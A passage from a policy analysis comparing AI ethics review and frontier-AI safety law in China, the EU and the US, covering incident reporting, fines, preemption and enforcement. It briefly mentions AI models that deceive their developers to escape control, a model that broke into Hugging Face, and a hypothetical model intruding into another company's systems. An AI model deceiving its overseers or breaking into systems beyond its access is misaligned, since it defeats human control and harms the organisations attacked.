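The ban does not mention advice or training, so a centre could apparently help a company write its application and then review it, judging its own work. Two centres could also re-examine each other's approvals, which would give both a reason to be lenient. Under the Measures, local authorities or ministries supervise the centres and would have to watch for both problems.

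Reviewers who are formally separate may also depend on the same software. In July 2026, developers at a Shanghai conference launched version 2.0 of Yijian, a system of AI agents for ethics review that now covers medical AI, the state broadcaster CCTV reported in *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026). Such a system could help committees that lack expertise, but if a company's committee and the outside panel both used it, they might repeat the same errors.

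### Whose interests the reviewers protect

Most projects never reach an outside panel, so a committee inside the organisation that wants to carry them out decides whether they go ahead. The organisation provides the committee's staff, office and budget. The Measures require "effective measures" to keep the committee independent but do not specify any, such as protecting members from dismissal.

The 2023 rules require some members to come from other organisations. But if only one of them attends a meeting of five, the four insiders can approve the project without that member's support. Organisations are also mainly responsible for investigating their own ethics violations, although a higher authority takes over if the organisation itself or its leaders are suspected. These are familiar weaknesses of company review, and the outside panel reduces them only for listed projects without a waiver.

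State control creates a different conflict. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, describes committees that must confirm that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". This is CSET's description, not the Chinese text's wording. But the final Measures treat public order as an ethical concern and list systems that can influence public opinion for extra review.

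Such a system could harm the public by spreading deepfakes or manipulating users, but it could also help citizens criticise officials. The same trigger covers both uses, and authorities who answer to the government organise the experts. Strong enforcement of the Measures would therefore not always protect the people an AI system affects. This objection is weaker for the dosing chatbot, because the state and the patients both want the dose to be right.

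### A six-month pilot

The industry ministry tested the Measures in a pilot that ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026. It covered provinces and cities with national AI pilot zones, and its tasks included setting up committees, building service centres and offering regular ethics courses, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Provincial authorities had to nominate one or two cities each and carry out at least three expert reviews, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. The ministry also wanted more than five technical standards and a database of ethical-risk cases, and it planned to check progress every month.

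These targets measure activity, so meeting them would show that officials can run the procedure but little about how strict it is. If a panel approved three projects out of three, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 63%, the upper limit at 95% confidence, calculated in the same way as the rule of three. The ministry also promised recognition and preferential funding to regions that performed well, which gives local officials a reason to report many completed reviews and few problems.

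The pilot ended only days before this was written in early December, so its summary reports could not yet be expected to provide much conclusive evidence. More useful evidence would be the number of working committees, how often they refuse or suspend projects, and whether anyone has been penalized. Little public information is available on any of these, even though the general rules have required committees and expert re-examination since 2023.

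Some Chinese experts share the concern about practice. A national society for science and technology ethics held its founding meeting in Shanghai on 27 and 28 November. *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (Liu, 2026) reports that Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the meeting that the field lacked action, not consensus, and that principles were hard to apply without concrete measures. The society plans to work on standards and training, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). Standards could give committees the thresholds that the Measures leave out, but someone would still have to check whether they apply them.

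## The European Union and the United States: mechanisms spread over many laws

China put most of its AI ethics arrangements into one regulation and left compensation to other laws. The European Union and the United States spread theirs over more laws and authorities. The EU's AI Act links several of these mechanisms. Congress has passed no comparable law, so the United States relies on voluntary federal commitments, state laws and lawsuits.

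### From the 2019 guidelines to the AI Act

In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group published its non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which expanded four principles into seven requirements. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's preamble refers to the seven requirements, and most of them reappear as duties for providers of "high-risk" systems.

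A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use, including employment, education and law enforcement, and a tool that ranks job applicants falls under employment. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, is high-risk when product-safety law requires an outside check of the product. The medical chatbot would probably meet this condition if it counted as a medical device.

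| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | What the AI Act asks of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can oversee the system and override it (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable, well-managed data (Article 10), with privacy left mainly to data protection law |
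| Transparency | Technical documents, logs and instructions for deployers (Articles 11 to 13) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data, and measures to correct it (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) |
| Accountability | A quality management system and correction of faults (Articles 17 and 20) |

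The environmental requirement became much weaker when it was written into law. The fairness requirement became a duty for providers to look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act sets no selection ratio at which a bias becomes unacceptable.

### A hiring tool under the Act

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that wants to sell a hiring tool to European employers must first set up a risk management process under Article 9 of the AI Act. It has to identify the risks that normal use and foreseeable misuse pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures to reduce them. It then tests the tool against metrics and thresholds it chose in advance. One provider could choose a minimum selection ratio of 0.80 and another 0.70.

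The next step is the conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider of a hiring tool does this check itself. It examines its own quality management system and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark that European products carry, and registers the tool in an EU database.

The employer must also assign oversight of the tool to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A public employer must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

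After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use. Suppose the data show an impact ratio of 0.55 for Black women. The provider has to update its risk assessment to reflect the finding and correct the tool if it breaks the rules. Monitoring can therefore reopen the earlier review, which many voluntary arrangements do not provide for. But employers hold much of the data, so the provider will find the gap only if they share it.

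The provider may also have to report the gap as a serious incident under Article 73. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally has 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to the national market surveillance authority, but only 10 days if somebody has died and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The authority then informs the bodies that protect fundamental rights, so an equality body could learn of a biased hiring tool before any applicant complained.

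That depends on the provider admitting that the ratio amounts to unlawful discrimination. An overdose in a hospital is plainly a serious incident, but a provider could argue that a low selection rate reflects legitimate job requirements and report nothing.

Article 99 sets maximum fines, each the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for using a banned form of AI, €15 million or 3% for a provider that breaches the high-risk duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. For small firms the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extended this concession to "small mid-caps", the next size up. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties fell from €15 million to €3 million. Each country decides how far its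 authorities can fine public bodies.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed them. National Law Review lists hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected.

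| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on harmful uses of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI for making sexual images of people without consent or of child abuse, and labelling duties for generative AI already on sale |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
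| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities |

The Act's articles on monitoring and incident reports cover only high-risk systems. The part of the Act that defines this category has been postponed, so the articles apply to few systems before December 2027, even though they were not postponed themselves.

Even then, the rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. If a provider sells the first copy of its hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. This exemption spares companies from redoing old work, but it gives them a reason to release products early and avoid major redesigns, including some that would make a tool fairer.

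In the regulation's preamble, the European Union gave two reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and member states were late in designating the national authorities due by 2 August 2025. Enforcing the duties on schedule would have been costly and perhaps unfair, because companies did not know how to meet them and the authorities were not in place. Yet the delay also means that governments face little consequence for missing their deadline, and rejected applicants must wait 16 months longer for protection.

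### Self-assessment without finished standards

Technical standards would supply the details that the Act omits. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, so a standard on bias could settle which ratios providers should calculate and what they should do if one is low. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish their work by April 2025.

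The lateness of the standards is more serious because so few systems undergo an outside assessment. Of the eight areas in Annex III, only biometrics, such as facial recognition, can require one. In the other seven, providers assess their own systems. Without a standard to follow, a provider of a hiring tool would decide for itself how to test the tool and whether it passed.

The case for self-assessment is that providers know their systems best, qualified assessors are scarce, and a market surveillance authority can later demand the documents and order a bad product off the market. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other seven areas. These safeguards work better if the authority knows which systems to check. Incident reports would help, as would complaints, which anyone who suspects a breach can file under Article 85. A person subject to an important decision based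 on a high-risk tool can also ask the deployer to explain the tool's role.

The Digital Omnibus made it harder for outsiders to check a provider's claim that its Annex III system is not high-risk. A provider can make this claim if, for example, the system only does a narrow clerical task such as putting résumés into a standard format. A tool that ranks applicants by profiling them cannot use this exemption. The provider still has to register the system, but no longer has to include a summary of its grounds for the claim. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but applicants and journalists will see only the conclusion. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness, since employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

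The amendments also ended the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring plans. Providers will get guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules apply. They can adapt monitoring to their own products, but authorities will find it harder to compare results across providers.

### Several supervisors for one tool

The EU has a single AI law, but as many as four public bodies can oversee one hiring tool. If a software company builds the tool on another developer's language model, a national authority supervises it. If the model's developer builds the tool itself, the Commission's AI Office supervises the developer, while a national authority still supervises the employers that use it. In either case, the data protection authority can investigate how the tool handles personal data, and an equality body can take up any discrimination.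 National authorities supervise a medical chatbot even when the model's developer builds it, because AI in regulated products is an exception to the AI Office's role.

The amended Act sets some rules for how these bodies work together. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months. Equality bodies can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the company if necessary. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

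Other rules limit how officials may use information. The EU has a separate law on large online platforms, and an AI system built into such a platform comes under both laws. According to the preamble, officials who obtain information under one law may use it to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from having evidence collected for one purpose used for another, but it also lets a company keep a damaging document out of a second investigation, even when the same institution runs both.

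Overlap with data protection law has caused a different problem, because checking whether a hiring tool disadvantages ethnic minorities requires data on ethnicity, which that law normally prohibits using this way. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems process this data to detect and correct bias. The amendments extend the exception to employers and other deployers, and to providers of other AI systems, under strict conditions. For example, the company must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The exception removes an obstacle to monitoring but does not require employers to monitor their tools.

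Companies may have to prove the same thing twice under the AI Act and product law. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will relax the AI Act's requirements because a product law already protects people equally well. Machinery has moved further outside the Act, and its own safety regulation will include equivalent AI rules that should apply by August 2028. Duplication will fall, but fairness could suffer if officials used to checking whether machines injure people apply the new rules narrowly.

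The law under which a provider reports an incident involving a medical device can depend on the type of harm. If a medical chatbot causes an overdose, its provider reports this under medical device law, but if it gives worse advice to one ethnic group, in breach of anti-discrimination law, the provider reports this under the AI Act. Both faults could have the same cause, such as poor training data, and an authority that received only one of the reports might miss that shared cause.

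### Compensation under a separate directive

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, so a rejected applicant gets nothing from them. Injured people have to seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive or national law. The Commission withdrew the proposal that would have helped victims of discrimination obtain evidence.

The laws could still support each other, because a breach of the AI Act could trigger the directive's presumption that a product was defective, which would help a patient win a claim over the medical chatbot. However, the directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, while the AI Act's duties for medical devices have been postponed to 2 August 2028. The postponement has weakened liability, because for almost 20 months the patient will have to rely on medical device law or other safety rules for this presumption.

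### American promises and state duties

The federal government relies largely on voluntary arrangements for the most capable models, while binding duties come from the states. One voluntary arrangement is the White House Accord. Trump also signed an executive order shortly before 4 June 2026 that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

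California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
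|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

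SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. It counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover is more than 15 times as high. A company that commits many violations could pay more, but the penalty for a single late report is unlikely to worry one of the largest developers.

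The state laws' definitions of an incident leave another gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with a federal draft from June 2026 and finds that they require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, while the draft does not. The state definitions also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control. If a model broke into another company's computers without causing such harm or deceiving its developer, the developer might not have to report it, even though other developers could learn from the near miss.

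New York has divided the work between two bodies. The Department of Financial Services registers large developers, oversees their incident reports and can issue safety rules, even for companies with no connection to finance. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also investigate possible harms and help develop policy.

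ASSET covers more than frontier models. James (2026), in *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, lists data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety. From June 2027 it will also enforce new protections for children who use chatbots, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). The same team could therefore notice a fault shared by a developer's frontier model and its chatbot for teenagers. But scams produce many more complaints than catastrophes, so the team could also spend all its time on them. Its lawyers can sue, but incident reports go to the financial department, so the team will depend on that department to pass them on.

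Attorneys general can also use general consumer-protection laws, as eight of them did against OpenAI in October 2026. They have begun to coordinate across states. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* describes a bipartisan group, led by the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, that will consult experts, develop basic safeguards and serve as a standing forum. OpenAI and Microsoft provided statements of support for the announcement. Companies can contribute knowledge to such a group, but its members may later have to sue them.

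These laws do little for a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address catastrophic risks. Texas has a broader AI law, but it bans discriminatory systems only where there is intent to discriminate, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. The applicant must rely on employment law, whose rules on disparate impact are in dispute, and on local measures such as New York City's audits.

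### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
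|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding standards and liability for developers |

The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on monitoring. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the version that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The MONITOR Act would rely more on review, because developers would need permission before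 each release.

The SAFE AI Act would combine more of the mechanisms than the other two. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Evaluators would test models before companies used them even internally, which could catch a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The proposal is still a discussion draft, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

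Putting these powers in one statute would not guarantee that they worked together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes three points about an earlier blueprint for federal testing that also apply here. First, a requirement to test models before release is effective only if the testing agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Second, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Third, liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, would attach consequences to breaching the other duties, but someone still has to turn that principle into a workable legal standard. On this view, FRONTIER and MONITOR depend on an assessment industry that hardly exists, and SAFE depends on a government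 agency that could hire fast enough.

### What fragmentation costs and what it buys

A developer that operates across the United States may have to report one incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, under partly different definitions. It pays lawyers to compare the rules, and its engineers may spend time on forms during an emergency. Officials duplicate work too, since each state needs its own people who understand frontier models. There may also be no agency responsible for problems that no one law clearly covers, such as biased hiring.

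Some of the cost is smaller than it looks. The strictest duties in both state laws fall on companies with large revenues, which can afford the paperwork, and the rules are converging. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and a company can largely reuse the same document from state to state.

In return, fragmentation protects the public when an enforcer is idle or captured by the industry it supervises. Suppose a national regulator punishes every serious breach in 80% of years and, under leaders friendly to the industry, none in the other 20%. If it is the only enforcer, 20% of serious breaches go unpunished. Now add three states, each with an independent 30% chance of acting on a breach. In the years when the regulator punishes nothing, the chance that no state acts on a given breach is 0.7 × 0.7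 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the overall share of breaches that go unpunished falls from 20% to about 7%. As with other layered mechanisms, the benefit shrinks if all the enforcers rely on the same incident reports, written by the company.

Having several enforcers helps much less when one of them abuses its power. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay in *Just Security*, argues that both have failed as overseers. Its author is a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a central promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures. The US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses, and some commentators saw the label as political retaliation. A state can sue a developer that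 federal officials have ignored, but it cannot release a model that they have wrongly blocked. If a regulator can block models, courts therefore need to be able to overturn its decisions quickly, however many other enforcers there are.

The essay recommends adding independent boards, watchdog groups, academic laboratories and user councils. Meta's board, for example, makes binding rulings on individual cases, but its wider recommendations do not bind the company, and Meta provides all its funding.

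### Federal override of state laws

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. This affects enforcement because a federal law can either set minimum requirements that states may exceed or bar states from going further. In December 2025, Trump tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress by issuing an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from the office of Sen. Chris Murphy, describes a bill to repeal the order.

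Proposals in Congress have moved from overriding state AI laws towards setting a federal minimum that states can exceed. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that it could displace state laws on frontier developers, while laws of general application and rules for chatbots would survive. Seven weeks later, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced a narrower bill. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally have left the states in charge of how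 people deploy and use AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft in September combined an override of state laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. None of the three proposals under consideration in December overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

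Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws want to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors put it in a statement on Capitol Releases. Their best argument is that catastrophic risks cross state borders, the federal government has intelligence that states lack, and a national agency would see incidents from every developer. They can also argue that voters in Ohio have no say in rules that California in effect sets for the whole industry.

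Opponents fear that weaker laws would replace working ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for mandatory federal standards and independent audits, with states free to go further. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override made it worse than no law.

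The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison helps show where the June draft was stronger and weaker than the state laws. The draft counted incidents that had not yet harmed anyone, which would have been an improvement. But it left out models that deceive their developers, and it covered only developers with revenues above $50 million, whereas the state laws apply some duties to frontier developers of any size. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers could have escaped the federal duties, while the override removed the state ones.

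Congress could create another gap if it overrode state laws immediately but its own rules took 18 months to take effect, as most of the SAFE AI Act's would. The affected subjects would have no binding rules in the meantime. An override would be easier to defend if each state duty lapsed only once a federal duty at least as strong had taken effect and an agency had the staff to enforce it.

Congress could also cut much of the duplication without removing any enforcers by adopting one definition of an incident and one reporting form that every state accepts. SB 53 already allows something similar by letting California's emergency office designate a federal reporting rule as an adequate substitute for the state's. A developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies its state reporting duty, and the attorney general can still sue if it does not follow the rule.
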